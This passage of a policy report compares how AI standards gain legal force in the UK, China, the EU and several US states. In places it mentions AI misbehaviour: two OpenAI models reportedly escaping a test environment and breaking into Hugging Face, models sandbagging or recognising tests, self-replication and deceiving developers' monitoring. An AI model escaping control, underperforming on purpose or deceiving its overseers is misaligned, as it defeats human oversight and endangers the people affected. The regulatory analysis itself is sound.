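These three subjects were at the top of the original code, and an official can check them without taking a device apart. The last requirement is weaker than it may seem, because a manufacturer must publish a minimum period for updates but can choose a short one. For serious violations, companies can be fined up to £10 million or 4% of their worldwide revenue, whichever is higher.

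The regulations set out the three duties in their own wording. They also treat a manufacturer as compliant if it meets certain provisions of EN 303 645, so the citation is indicative. The citation is also dated, because the regulations, as ministers made them in 2023, refer to the June 2020 edition. ETSI published a new edition in September 2024.

The government's AI cyber security code, from January 2025, also has 13 principles and has followed the same path as far as becoming a European standard. ETSI published a technical specification based on it that April, and had turned this into the standard, EN 304 223, by January 2026. But no equivalent of the 2022 Act requires AI developers to follow it. If binding rules took as long to follow the AI code as they did the device code, they would arrive in mid-2030.

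Even then, they would do little to reduce the most severe dangers. The AI code is mainly about protecting AI systems from attackers who, for example, tamper with training data or hide instructions in a document the system reads. Better protection of model weights could make some kinds of self-replication harder, but the code does not test whether a model deceives people or helps them make weapons.

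A government's plan to convert a voluntary text may also fail, as happened in Australia and Canada.

### Objections to making law from standards

Critics object that making standards mandatory lets private organisations write the law. In 2024, NTIA listed industry's dominance over other participants among the main weaknesses of AI standard-setting. China has a similar problem. In June 2026, the news website Xinhuanet, CAICT and others published a safety guide for AI assistants. Xinhua's report on the guide recommends connecting assistants to an authoritative knowledge base and presents Xinhua's own news archive as a suitable one. If a regulator made that advice binding, one of the guide's publishers could gain customers.

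One reply is that officials still decide what becomes law. With a dated citation, they can read the exact text before they adopt it. The reply is much weaker for undated citations, since a committee can then change the law by revising its own document. If a citation is indicative, companies can comply in another way. In China, mandatory standards need government approval, and the Standardization Law prohibits using standards to exclude competitors. Officials also need the engineers' knowledge. In 1995, the US Congress told federal agencies to use standards from voluntary bodies where practical instead of writing their own.

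Another objection is that people may have to pay to read the law. NTIA found that eleven standards cited by commenters in its AI accountability inquiry cost more than $1,700 in total. The public could not see at least one draft on assessing the impact of AI systems without membership or access through a national standards body.

Standards organisations reply that sales pay for the drafting. In the leading US case on this conflict, *American Society for Testing and Materials v. Public.Resource.Org*, three standards organisations sued a non-profit that had posted their standards online without permission. In September 2023 the federal appeals court in Washington ruled that free, non-commercial posting of standards that governments had incorporated into law was fair use, an exception to copyright. The court found that the organisations had not shown serious harm to their sales from the posting.

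The court did not rule that a standard loses its copyright when a law cites it, and it did not require anyone to publish the text. Public access in the United States can therefore still depend on a volunteer obtaining and posting a copy. China's Standardization Law requires the texts of mandatory standards to be available free of charge, but only encourages free access to recommended ones. ETSI also publishes its standards for free, so a British manufacturer can read EN 303 645 without paying.

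Making a standard mandatory can also lock in a rule while the technology changes. NTIA notes that an ISO/IEC standard usually takes about three years from proposal to publication, and China's law generally allows up to five years between reviews of a standard. Model generations are much shorter than either. Zhao (2026) points out in *合理配置智能体应用中网络安全保护义务*, a commentary in the newspaper *Legal Daily*, that the technology, business models and division of labour behind AI agents have not yet settled. A detailed rule written for today's agents could be outdated by its first review.

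Drafters can reduce this risk by putting the required result in the binding text and the method in a document that is easier to revise, as China did with its practice guides on labelling. This works well for labels because the result (viewers can tell that AI made the image) stays the same when the software changes. It works less well where researchers still disagree about the result, such as how much help with biology is too much.

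### Which Chinese drafts may be next

AI agents are the closest to getting mandatory rules. In July 2026 Xinhua reported that the Standardization Administration had approved a project for a mandatory national standard, *Basic Security Requirements for AI Agent Applications*, and called it the first of its kind in the world. The CAC's parent office is in charge of the project. China Mobile, a state-owned telecommunications company, leads the drafting with a state standards institute and the national cybersecurity emergency response team. The standard will cover agents offered to the public, and the drafters intend to turn general safety "red lines" into requirements testers can check. Regulators could then use the standard to decide which agents may enter the market.

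The project has mandatory status from the start, so the drafters do not have to publish a recommended version first. They have not yet written the standard, but they can draw on a good deal of earlier work. AI Safety in China's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* (2026) describes a 90-page report in which TC260 identified 11 threats from agents and proposed eight standards, six of them for the next one to two years. The report mostly covers practical problems such as data leaks and the unauthorised use of tools. It also recommends limits on agents' autonomy and ways for people to intervene.

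The Xinhuanet guide is more detailed, though it is not a national standard. It says developers should give agents only the permissions they need, run them in isolated environments and have a person review dangerous operations. In finance, a person must review every operation that moves money. Assessors can check these measures by inspecting an agent's settings and trying to break into it.

TC260's draft standard on grading AI applications, from 15 July 2026, would probably become binding by citation. According to China Briefing, developers and operators would classify an application by where people use it, what task it does and how capable and autonomous it is. They would then combine the likelihood and severity of each risk to place it on one of five levels, from "low" to "extraordinarily major", and the strictest result would decide the overall level. (China Briefing gives the deadline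 for comments as 13 September 2027, but this may be an error for 2026, which would make the period exactly 60 days.)

A regulator could give the grades consequences with a one-sentence rule, for example by requiring a licence for every application at the top two levels. China Briefing expects heavier filing, assessment or licensing duties could follow. It also advises companies to design their products around a target level. This suggests a weakness in the grading, because companies that grade their own applications will have a reason to grade them too low if a high grade is expensive.

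A regulation would also have to specify which document's levels it means. In TC260's draft, the fifth level is for the most dangerous applications, while in the Xinhuanet guide it is for the assistants with the best protection.

The filing procedure may expand at the same time. Zhao reports that a new national plan for 2026 to 2030 calls for better assessment and filing of agents, models that run on users' devices, and services that imitate people. Officials could then require a company to show that its agent meets the mandatory standard before launching it.

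Other voluntary texts are further from becoming mandatory. In May 2026 TC260 published TC260-005, a set of ethics and safety guidelines for AI applications. SESEC's *Translation of Official Interpretation of TC260-005 Ethics-Safety Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Applications* (2026) lists nine principles, including that control remains with humans. "Maintain human control" is also one of the minimum requirements, but to enforce it, an inspector would need to know which actions a person must be able to stop, and how fast.

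No mandatory Chinese AI standard yet covers deception by models, self-replication or CBRN misuse. GB 45438's labelling rules prevent people from mistaking AI-generated content for human work, but a correctly labelled answer can still be deceptive. The agent standard may come closer, because the risks Xinhua lists include agents that exceed their permissions or depart from their users' intentions. An agent that copied itself to another computer without authorisation would probably do both, so a rule on permissions could prohibit self-replication of this kind without mentioning it. However, like the filing procedure, the standard will not cover internal use, and Xinhua's list of risks does not include weapons.

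## Presumption of conformity in the European Union

In the European Union, a company may ignore a technical standard, but it then has to show by other means that its product complies with the law. If it follows the standard, the authorities must treat the product as lawful until they can show that it is not. This presumption of conformity applies only to harmonised standards, which European standards bodies write at the European Commission's request and the Commission then lists in the EU's Official Journal.

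The EU's AI Act offers the presumption of conformity to providers of general-purpose AI models and of high-risk AI systems, such as software that ranks job applicants. By late October 2026, the Commission had listed only one standard under the Act, on quality management. Developers of the most capable models can instead follow a voluntary code of practice, but doing so does not give them the presumption.

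### Why companies follow a standard they could ignore

Since 1985, EU legislators have written broad safety requirements for ordinary products, for example that a toy must not injure a child, and left the technical details to standards bodies. *The European approach to regulating AI through technical standards* points out that the AI Act follows this product safety approach, unlike the EU's earlier laws on data and online platforms.

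For example, the Act requires a high-risk system to have an "appropriate level of accuracy" but gives no figure. The maker of the hiring software has to choose a figure and defend it to an inspector, unless there is a standard, in which case it can show that it followed the relevant clauses. The legal requirement is the same either way, but the European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that the presumption shifts the burden of proof to the public authorities.

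Following the standard can also let a company avoid an outside inspection. The maker of a remote biometric identification system may assess its own product if it has fully applied harmonised standards or common specifications, the Commission's substitute for them. Otherwise it must hire an independent assessor, which the Act calls a notified body.

### Article 40, from request to rebuttal

The process starts when the Commission requests standards and specifies which legal requirements they should cover. In May 2023, before the Act was law, it asked two standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, for standards on high-risk AI. In documents revising the request, the Commission ties the presumption to Articles 9 to 15 of the Act, which run from risk management to cybersecurity. The request covers ten subjects in all, including human oversight and data quality.

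A joint committee of the two bodies, JTC 21, writes the drafts. Experts from companies, universities and civil society join through their national standards institutes, and Commission officials attend the meetings as observers. The committee can adopt an international standard if it fits the Act. The Commission decided that ISO/IEC 42001, on AI management systems, does not fit because its goals and definitions differ from the Act's. National members comment and vote on a draft in the "enquiry" stage, and a second, formal vote normally follows before publication.

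A standard creates the presumption only once the European Commission publishes its reference in the Official Journal, not when the standards bodies publish the standard itself. The Commission told the EU's Ombudsman that it first reviews the finished standard and, if the result is positive, adopts a decision to publish the reference. An annex to the standard shows which clause corresponds to which legal requirement.

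That annex matters because the presumption applies only "to the extent that those standards cover those requirements or obligations" (*Article 40*, artificialintelligenceact.eu). A company that follows a cybersecurity standard therefore still has to prove that its training data are good enough.

An authority can rebut the presumption by showing that the company did not follow the standard, or that the system breaks the law anyway. It can also act against a high-risk system that meets every requirement but still endangers people. If the standard itself is flawed, a member state or the European Parliament can object to it, and the Commission can withdraw or restrict the reference.

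Meanwhile, national standards institutes adopt the text. The rules cited on the cover of CEN-CENELEC's draft standard *AI Risk Management* (2026) require members to give a finished European standard the status of a national one and to withdraw national standards that conflict with it. The British institute, BSI, is still a member, so the same text becomes a British Standard even though the AI Act does not apply in Britain. There it is an ordinary voluntary standard and gives no presumption of conformity.

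### One finished standard and a postponed law

The one harmonised standard is EN 18286, which sets out the quality management system that AI system providers need. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) describes it as the first standard to support the Act. According to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*, it was adopted on 12 July 2026 and listed in the Official Journal on 14 October. Portail Qualité, a Luxembourg government site, counts 18 published documents from JTC 21, including one on competence requirements for professional AI ethicists, but most of them have no legal effect.

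The table shows EN 18286 and three of the drafts, which have the prefix "prEN". The forecasts come from iTeh Standards' catalogue entries for *prEN 18282* and *prEN 18229-1*.

| Standard | Subject | Position in late 2026 | Forecast publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| EN 18286 | Quality management | In the Official Journal since 14 October | Already published |
| prEN 18282 | Cybersecurity | Enquiry since 7 May | January 2027 |
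| prEN 18228 | Risk management | Enquiry draft dated May | Not given |
| prEN 18229-1 | Logging, or automatic records of what a system does | Enquiry since 28 May | May 2027 |

The logging draft entered enquiry more than 15 months after the due date in the catalogue. The whole programme is late. The standards bodies missed their original deadline of April 2025 and then an extended one of August 2025, according to the European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026).

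In response, CEN and CENELEC shortened their procedure. Their *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes an "exceptional and temporary measure" that lets them skip the formal vote if the enquiry result is positive. They would then address comments from the enquiry in the next version. A standard could therefore give companies a presumption of conformity before its drafters have corrected its known faults.

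Legislators also postponed the law's high-risk rules. The European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) reports that the Commission first proposed applying these rules only once the necessary standards and other support tools were in place, so slow drafting could have delayed them. The Parliament and the Council instead set fixed dates in *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. Its recitals attribute the delay to the late arrival of standards and other guidance and the late creation of national authorities.

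The rules for high-risk uses such as hiring now start on 2 December 2027, 16 months later than planned. Those for AI inside regulated products, such as lifts, start on 2 August 2028, a year later than planned. The quality management rules follow the same dates, so even EN 18286 gives a presumption of conformity with a duty that providers do not yet have.

The new dates leave little time for further delays. The Commission took three months to list EN 18286 after its adoption. If the logging standard comes out in May 2027 and its listing takes as long, companies will have about three months to apply it before the first deadline. Because the dates are fixed, companies will have to comply without the standard if it is delayed any further.

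### The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice

The Commission has not yet requested standards on general-purpose models, according to the European Parliament's briefing. Article 56 of the AI Act provides for codes of practice on these models. Independent experts drafted the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice with comments from around a thousand participants, and the Commission published it on 10 July 2025. Its three chapters cover transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter applies only to models with "systemic risk", meaning models capable enough to cause serious harm across the EU. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations.

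The first list of signatories, in August 2025, had about two dozen companies, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. No major Chinese developer was on the list.

A signatory can use the code to demonstrate that it meets the Act's obligations, but regulators do not have to presume that it does. The recitals of the Digital Omnibus state that codes have "limited" legal effect and do not grant a presumption of conformity. For that reason, legislators removed the Commission's power to approve a code through a formal legal act. Signing still has considerable practical advantages. The Commission said in its July 2025 guidelines that it would focus on whether signatories kept to the code, and it must take their commitments into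 account when setting a fine.

A company that does not sign the code has the same legal duties and must show "alternative adequate means" of meeting them. The guidelines suggest that non-signatories, such as Meta, which rejected the code, carry out a gap analysis comparing their own measures with those in the code. The guidelines also warn non-signatories to expect more requests for information and for access to their models.

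| | Follows a harmonised standard | Signs the code | Does neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Available for general-purpose models in late 2026 | No | Yes | Yes |
| Starting point for the regulator | Presumes compliance with whatever the standard covers | Checks whether the company keeps to the code | Asks the company to justify its own method |
| Can the regulator still find a violation? | Yes | Yes | Yes |

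### CBRN misuse and loss of control in the code

The safety chapter names four risks that every signatory with a systemic-risk model must assess: CBRN misuse, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. For CBRN, the signatory must assess whether a model makes an attack or accident significantly easier to cause or its result significantly worse. The chapter lists deception and self-replication among the possible sources of loss of control. The code therefore covers all three dangers in TC260-003's clause, but it also sets out steps for the developer to take.

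A signatory first defines levels of risk, usually by what a model can do. For biological weapons, a model might reach one level when it can guide a novice through a difficult laboratory procedure. The signatory tests the model, adds a safety margin for errors in the tests, and releases the model only if it judges the remaining risk acceptable. It must send its reasoning and results to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. It must normally also bring in independent evaluators.

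Two provisions cover problems that most standards leave out. One requires testers to reduce the chance that a model deceives them, for instance by underperforming on purpose. The other requires a company to send the AI Office a first report within five days if a model copies its own weights out of the company's systems in a serious security breach.

The code lets each company choose its own limits, as NIST's drafts on misuse do, but the AI Office sees the company's reasoning and can challenge it.

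Even the organisational duties need interpretation. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) is about one of the code's ten safety commitments, which covers who inside a company is responsible for risk. Signatories must assign four roles: overseeing risks, owning them, supporting and monitoring the people who own them, and providing assurance that the system works. The report gives companies a detailed checklist for assigning these roles, and an inspector could use it too. The same commitment also requires a "healthy risk culture", which is much harder to inspect.

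### What the AI Office has done with its powers

The obligations for general-purpose models took effect in August 2025, but the Commission could not begin to enforce them until 2 August 2026, according to Euronews' *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?* (2026). Under the new powers described in 高's *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (2026), the AI Office can demand documents (Article 91), evaluate a model and require access to it (Article 92), order corrections (Article 93), impose fines (Article 101) and have a model taken off the market.

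*The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The percentage therefore sets the limit for any company with a turnover above €500 million. A developer with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million. The Commission can also fine a company for withholding information or refusing access, even if the model is safe.

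On 24 August the AI Office sent model providers its first formal requests for information, according to Mätzler in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mätzler's firm represents such providers in the EU and had found the office very cooperative until then. The office now expected providers to have their documents ready, and either to have signed the code or to comply with its three chapters in another way. It asked providers of systemic-risk models extra questions. It also opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers, and appointed a lead scientific adviser to support model testing.

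The office's capacity is a weak point. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that the evaluation unit had 36 staff when the powers took effect. In July, OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had left their test environment and broken into the AI platform Hugging Face. Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of this from a company blog post and called on the office to use its powers more actively.

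National authorities, which will supervise most high-risk systems, are further behind. By March 2026 only eight member states had told the Commission which office would be their single point of contact, although the deadline was August 2025. If no authority has the staff to rebut the presumption of conformity, systems that benefit from it will almost certainly be treated as compliant.

### Court rulings on harmonised standards

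The EU's Court of Justice treats harmonised standards as part of EU law, although private bodies write them and companies may ignore them. The leading case, *James Elliott Construction v Irish Asphalt* (2016), began with a youth centre in Dublin whose floors and ceilings cracked because the crushed rock beneath it contained pyrite. The court ruled that it could interpret the harmonised standard that applied to the rock, because the Commission had requested the standard, supervised the process and given it legal effect by listing it in the Official Journal.

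The court also held that the presumption does not bind a national judge deciding whether goods were fit for sale under ordinary contract law. An AI company could therefore satisfy the regulator by following a harmonised standard and still lose a lawsuit brought by a dissatisfied customer.

In March 2024 the court also held that the Commission had to disclose four standards, mostly on toys, to Public.Resource.Org, the non-profit from the American copyright dispute, and Right to Know, an Irish group. It reasoned that there is a public interest in people being able to see the rules that a product has to meet. The court did not abolish copyright in standards or order the standards bodies to give them away. But anyone who wants to read EN 18286 without buying it now has a strong argument for requesting it from the Commission.

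Access to finished standards does not make the drafting process more open. In July 2025, a non-governmental organisation complained that private bodies were writing far-reaching AI standards without enough transparency. In her decision on the complaint, *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), the European Ombudsman found no maladministration and accepted that the Commission reviews the substance of the standards, but she urged it to press the standards bodies for more open procedures.

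### Where the presumption fails

A listed standard keeps its legal effect until the Commission withdraws or replaces the reference, even if the technology has changed. Suppose a cybersecurity standard names the attacks a company has to test for, and researchers discover a new one a month after the listing. A company that tested only for the old attacks is still presumed to conform. An authority would have to prove that the system does not meet the Act's requirements, which takes time and expertise, while attackers can use the new method immediately.

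An up-to-date standard can also measure the wrong thing. EN 18286 covers a provider's procedures, and a company with excellent procedures can still build a system that discriminates against older applicants. The presumption then applies only to the company's quality management.

No presumption covers deception, self-replication or CBRN misuse, because the high-risk standards were not designed for them and no standards for general-purpose models exist. The Commission could request them, but a premature standard might be worse than none. If it relied on a test that a model can recognise and manipulate, a developer could pass the test, claim the presumption and leave the AI Office to prove that the model is dangerous. Under the code, the developer still has to justify its methods, and the office can ask for better ones as research improves.

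Neither arrangement covers a model that a company uses only for its own research, because the Act's duties mostly depend on placing a model on the EU market. Safe harbours in American state law give companies a defence if they follow a named standard, which raises a similar problem when the standard is outdated or incomplete.

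## Safe harbours and duties to address standards in US state law

American states do not approve AI standards as the European Commission does, but several refer to voluntary standards in their AI laws. They use four legal devices:

- a defence, or safe harbour, for a company that follows a named framework
- a presumption that a company took reasonable care
- a duty to explain publicly how a company takes standards into account
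- a duty to publish a safety framework and keep to it

Texas's AI law contains both the defence and the presumption. Colorado enacted both in 2024 but replaced the law before it took effect. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, imposes the duty to explain and the duty to follow a published framework. New York and Illinois have passed similar laws that take effect in 2027. If a developer promised to test a model for weapons risks but released it without doing so, only the duty to follow a published framework would clearly lead to a penalty.

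### The defence and the presumption in Texas

The Texas Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Protection* (2025) is a chapter of the state's business code that has applied since 1 January 2026. It prohibits a short list of mostly deliberate abuses, such as building an AI system to encourage suicide, violence or crime. The attorney general enforces it and must give a company 60 days to correct a violation before suing. Fines for violations that a company cannot correct range from $80,000 to $200,000.

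A company is not liable if it discovers a violation through feedback, testing, following state agencies' guidelines or an internal review. Only the internal review depends on a standard. It counts if the company "substantially complies with the most recent version" of NIST's generative AI profile, AI 600-1, "or another nationally or internationally recognized risk management framework".

The law firm Greenberg Traurig describes this clause as a safe harbour for "substantial compliance" with such frameworks. *Incentives or Obligations?*, Fryc's analysis for the think tank Future of Privacy Forum, also presents it as a defence for companies that comply. The statute is narrower than either summary. Following all of NIST's suggestions does not give a company a defence under this clause if it first hears of a violation from the attorney general, and a company whose own testers found the problem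 has the defence even if it has never read the profile.

The Texas law cites the NIST profile without a date, so if NIST revises the profile, the defence changes immediately. A 2018 Ohio law protects companies from some lawsuits over data breaches if they follow a recognised cybersecurity framework and, unlike the Texas law, gives them a year to adapt when the framework changes.

The Texas presumption is a single sentence that creates a "rebuttable presumption that a person used reasonable care as required under this chapter". The attorney general can overcome it with evidence. The presumption has no conditions, so a company benefits whether or not it follows a standard. But it has little practical use, because the chapter's prohibitions are mostly about intent and none requires reasonable care. The sentence closely resembles one in Colorado's 2024 act, which did impose a duty of care.

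### What remains of the Colorado act

Colorado's 2024 act, SB 24-205, required companies that developed or used high-risk AI systems to take reasonable care to prevent "algorithmic discrimination". The statutory text that the software trade group BSA (2024) marked up with proposed changes defines this as unlawful differential treatment or impact that disfavours people because of characteristics such as age, race or disability. In a suit by the attorney general, the court would presume that a company had taken reasonable care if it had carried out the specific duties in the act.

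The act provided a separate defence for a company that discovered and corrected its own violation and otherwise complied with NIST's voluntary AI Risk Management Framework or a comparable one. As Fryc points out, it also required companies using high-risk systems to have a risk management programme that aligned with such a framework.

Colorado's 2024 AI act will not take effect (Morrison Foerster, 2026). The legislature postponed its start date from February to June 2026, and xAI challenged it in federal court. The attorney general promised not to enforce it, according to the law firm Lowenstein Sandler. *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law* (Scace, 2026) reports that the court temporarily blocked enforcement on 27 April 2026. Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement on 14 May.

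The replacement, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), contains no defence or presumption based on a standard. It requires companies to tell people when software materially influences decisions about matters such as jobs, housing or loans, and lets people who receive an unfavourable decision ask for human review. Compliance with the new law is expressly no defence to a claim under any other law. The legislature budgeted $46,190 for the attorney general's department to carry it out, assuming this would take 40% of one employee's time.

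The new law is due to take effect on 1 January 2027, but xAI's case could delay it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026).

### California's duties to explain and to comply

SB 53 came a year after Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a tougher bill that would have created new liability for harm and required developers to include a way to shut down their models. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes SB 53 as a lighter, more flexible framework that lets companies fill in the details of its requirements as best practices develop.

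Most of the California law's duties fall on "large frontier developers", which are companies with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The computing threshold is ten times the level at which the EU presumes systemic risk. Because it measures computing rather than ability, a developer with efficient methods could build a very capable model that the law does not cover. California's Department of Technology must recommend each year, starting by 1 January 2027, whether to update the definitions.

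The enacted text in GovBuddy's *SB 53* requires a large developer to "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a frontier AI framework, the statute's term for a developer's safety framework. The framework must describe how the developer "approaches" ten subjects, one of which is "incorporating national standards, international standards, and industry-consensus best practices".

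The developer must describe its approach to standards but does not have to adopt any particular one. The legislature neither defined "national standards" nor named any. A developer could probably comply by explaining that it had considered NIST's profile and rejected most of its suggestions. The California Governor's Office (2025) summarised the duty as describing how the company "has incorporated" standards, which overstates what the statute requires.

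The duty to "comply with" the framework has more force because it makes a company's own promises legally binding. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation if a large developer departs from its framework, fails to publish a required document or fails to report a serious incident. The same penalty applies to materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless they were reasonable and made in good faith.

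The legislature found that major developers already published frameworks voluntarily, but that some did not report consistently or fully enough. SB 53 therefore made publishing a framework compulsory but let developers decide most of its content.

Unlike China's filing procedure, SB 53 also covers models that a company uses only internally. The framework must explain how the developer manages the risks of this internal use, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. The developer must also send summaries of its assessments to the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally every three months. The public has no right to see these summaries.

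### How SB 53 defines weapons help and deception

The developer's framework has to address "catastrophic risk", which the legislature defined as the risk of a single incident causing death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage. The harm must result from a model that gives "expert-level assistance" to someone making or releasing a CBRN weapon, evades the control of its developer or user, or commits a cyberattack or certain serious crimes without meaningful human oversight.

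The law excludes information that is publicly available in a substantially similar form, unless the other source is also a foundation model. To judge whether the law covers a model's answers about weapons, a developer therefore has to compare them with what people can find elsewhere, as researchers do in uplift trials.

Developers must report "critical safety incidents" within 15 days of discovering them. These include a model using "deceptive techniques" against its own developer to undermine the developer's controls or monitoring, but only if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Deceiving users or an independent evaluator does not meet the definition unless the model also deceives its developer.

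SB 53 does not mention self-replication. Unauthorised removal of a model's weights, whether by a person or by the model itself, is a reportable incident only if it results in death or injury. If a model copied itself to another company's computer and nobody was hurt, its developer would have to report this only if the model had also deceived the developer in the way described above. The EU's code of practice is stricter and requires developers to report serious breaches of this kind within five days.

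The same gap affects real incidents. When two OpenAI models left their test environment in 2026 and broke into Hugging Face, the reported harm was far below SB 53's threshold for a catastrophe. The law probably did not require OpenAI to report the incident unless the models had deceived the company in a way that showed a higher catastrophic risk.

### Federal guidance as a substitute

SB 53 has one clause under which following federal guidance counts as compliance. The Office of Emergency Services may designate a federal law, regulation or "guidance document" whose incident-reporting rules are at least substantially equivalent to California's. A developer can then declare that it will follow the federal document instead, and the state treats it as complying with SB 53's incident-reporting section as long as it does.

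A developer that makes this declaration and then departs from the federal document violates California law, even if the document is voluntary at the federal level. Non-binding NIST advice on reporting incidents could therefore become enforceable against companies that chose to use it in California. The clause does not affect the duty to publish and follow a safety framework, so a company that follows AI 600-1 would still have to do both.

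### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act takes most of its wording from California's law. The amended text, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, requires a large developer to describe "in detail" how it "handles" standards, while California's law requires it to describe how it "approaches" them. New York's verb might make it harder for a company to comply with a vague paragraph. A new office in the Department of Financial Services can also make rules (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*), and could use them to specify what a good description contains.

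New York also requires large developers to file a disclosure statement before they develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state. This resembles China's filing procedure, but the statement covers only matters such as the company's name, owners and contact details, and officials do not test the model.

Illinois went further than either state with SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* describes it as the first state law to require independent audits of frontier developers. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) says the audits and the duty to publish and keep a framework both start in 2028.

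| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027, with framework and audits from January 2028 |
| Duty on standards | Describe how it "approaches" them | Describe "in detail" how it "handles" them | Describe how it "approaches" them |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Annual independent audit | No | No | Yes |
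| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Federal guidance can replace | Incident reporting | Incident reporting | The whole act, if it requires equivalent audits |

The description of the Illinois penalties comes from the law firm Latham & Watkins. The other details of the Illinois law here come from the version the state Senate passed, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. Under that version, the auditor must have no financial interest in the developer and has access to unredacted documents. The auditor reports whether the developer has substantially complied, and the developer publishes a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days.

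Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) presents the audit as a move from self-reported compliance to independent verification. But the auditor checks whether the company followed the law and its own framework, so a company with an undemanding framework could pass easily. The bill also calls for audits "consistent with generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", but PwC complained to NTIA that AI auditing lacked such standards.

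California also considered requiring audits. A draft of SB 53 analysed by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee would have required them from 2030, to give a young auditing industry time to grow, but the enacted law does not include them. Late amendments also cut California's maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, according to an analysis for the California Legislature. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports that New York made the same cut for a first violation and reduced the maximum for later ones from $30 million to $3 million.

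### A skipped weapons test

Suppose a developer with $20 billion in annual revenue writes in its framework that it will test every new model for CBRN misuse before release, as NIST suggests. The developer then falls behind schedule and releases a model across the United States without testing it, but nobody is harmed.

In Texas, neither the defence nor the presumption matters, because the company has not broken the AI law. The law does not require developers to test for weapons risks, and skipping a test is not the same as intending to encourage violence. If the attorney general found another violation, the missing test could be evidence that the company did not substantially comply with NIST's profile. The company could answer that it had followed most of the profile's roughly 200 other suggestions.

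A presumption of reasonable care would matter more in a state that required such care. The company would be presumed to have taken reasonable care, and the attorney general could try to rebut that by showing that managers knew about the test and skipped it. Colorado's 2024 act would not have helped even if it had taken effect, because its duty of care concerned discrimination.

The company has probably met California's duty to address standards, because it published an explanation of how it uses NIST's advice. But it failed to comply with its own framework when it skipped the test, and the attorney general can seek up to $1 million for that violation. SB 53 also requires the company to summarise its risk assessments and their results in a report with each new model. If it falsely claims in the report that it did the test, it risks a further penalty, but if it admits that it did not, it gives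 the attorney general evidence of the original violation.

If the company's report is vague, officials might never learn from it that the company skipped the tests. They would then depend on employees to tell them, and SB 53 protects employees who do so if they have reasonable cause to believe that the company has violated the law. In Illinois from 2028, an auditor could ask for the test results and discover that there were none, though perhaps months after the release.

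New York could also impose a penalty from 2027 and Illinois from 2028. The maximum fines for a first violation in each state would total $3 million, about 80 minutes of the company's revenue. That would be a weak reason to delay a profitable model, though the bad publicity could cost much more. None of the three acts requires a model to pass a weapons test before release.

The company could also have avoided the violation by promising less. A framework that commits it to "assess CBRN risks as appropriate" is much harder to violate than one that names a test and a date. The company could also have removed the promise before the release, since SB 53 allows 30 days to publish a changed framework with a justification. A court might reject a change made to avoid a violation, but the act does not expressly prohibit it. Companies that declare a voluntary standard in China have a similar reason to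 promise little.

### Complaints and enforcement so far

Only Texas and California could have enforced these laws in 2026, and no penalty in either state appears to have become public by early December.

An early allegation under SB 53 resembled the example of the skipped test. In February 2026 The Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking the law by releasing its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI had treated the model as highly capable in cybersecurity. The group argued that OpenAI's framework therefore required safeguards against the model acting contrary to its developer's intentions, and that the company had not put them in place. OpenAI denied any violation. It said the safeguards were necessary only for a model that could also work autonomously for long periods, and that the framework's wording was ambiguous.

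The dispute shows that enforcement depends heavily on how a company words its promises. An attorney general would have to prove what OpenAI's framework meant before proving that OpenAI had departed from it. A developer that writes its own rules can benefit from their ambiguity, but it also has to defend its interpretation in public.

More information should be available in 2027, when California's Office of Emergency Services begins publishing annual reports on critical safety incidents. The office will anonymise and combine data from different companies, so readers will not be able to tell which developer reported an incident.

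### Do safe harbours reward paperwork?

Critics argue that safe harbours protect companies that keep good records, even if their products are no safer than anyone else's. NIST's voluntary guidance is especially open to this objection. Baker McKenzie's *The growing importance of the NIST AI Risk Management Framework* quotes NIST describing the framework's companion Playbook as "neither a checklist nor set of steps to be followed in its entirety". The law firm nonetheless advises companies that want to comply to go through each suggested action, document whether it is relevant and list what they have done about it. A company could do all of this and still release a dangerous model, while a safer competitor with poor records would have no safe-harbour defence.

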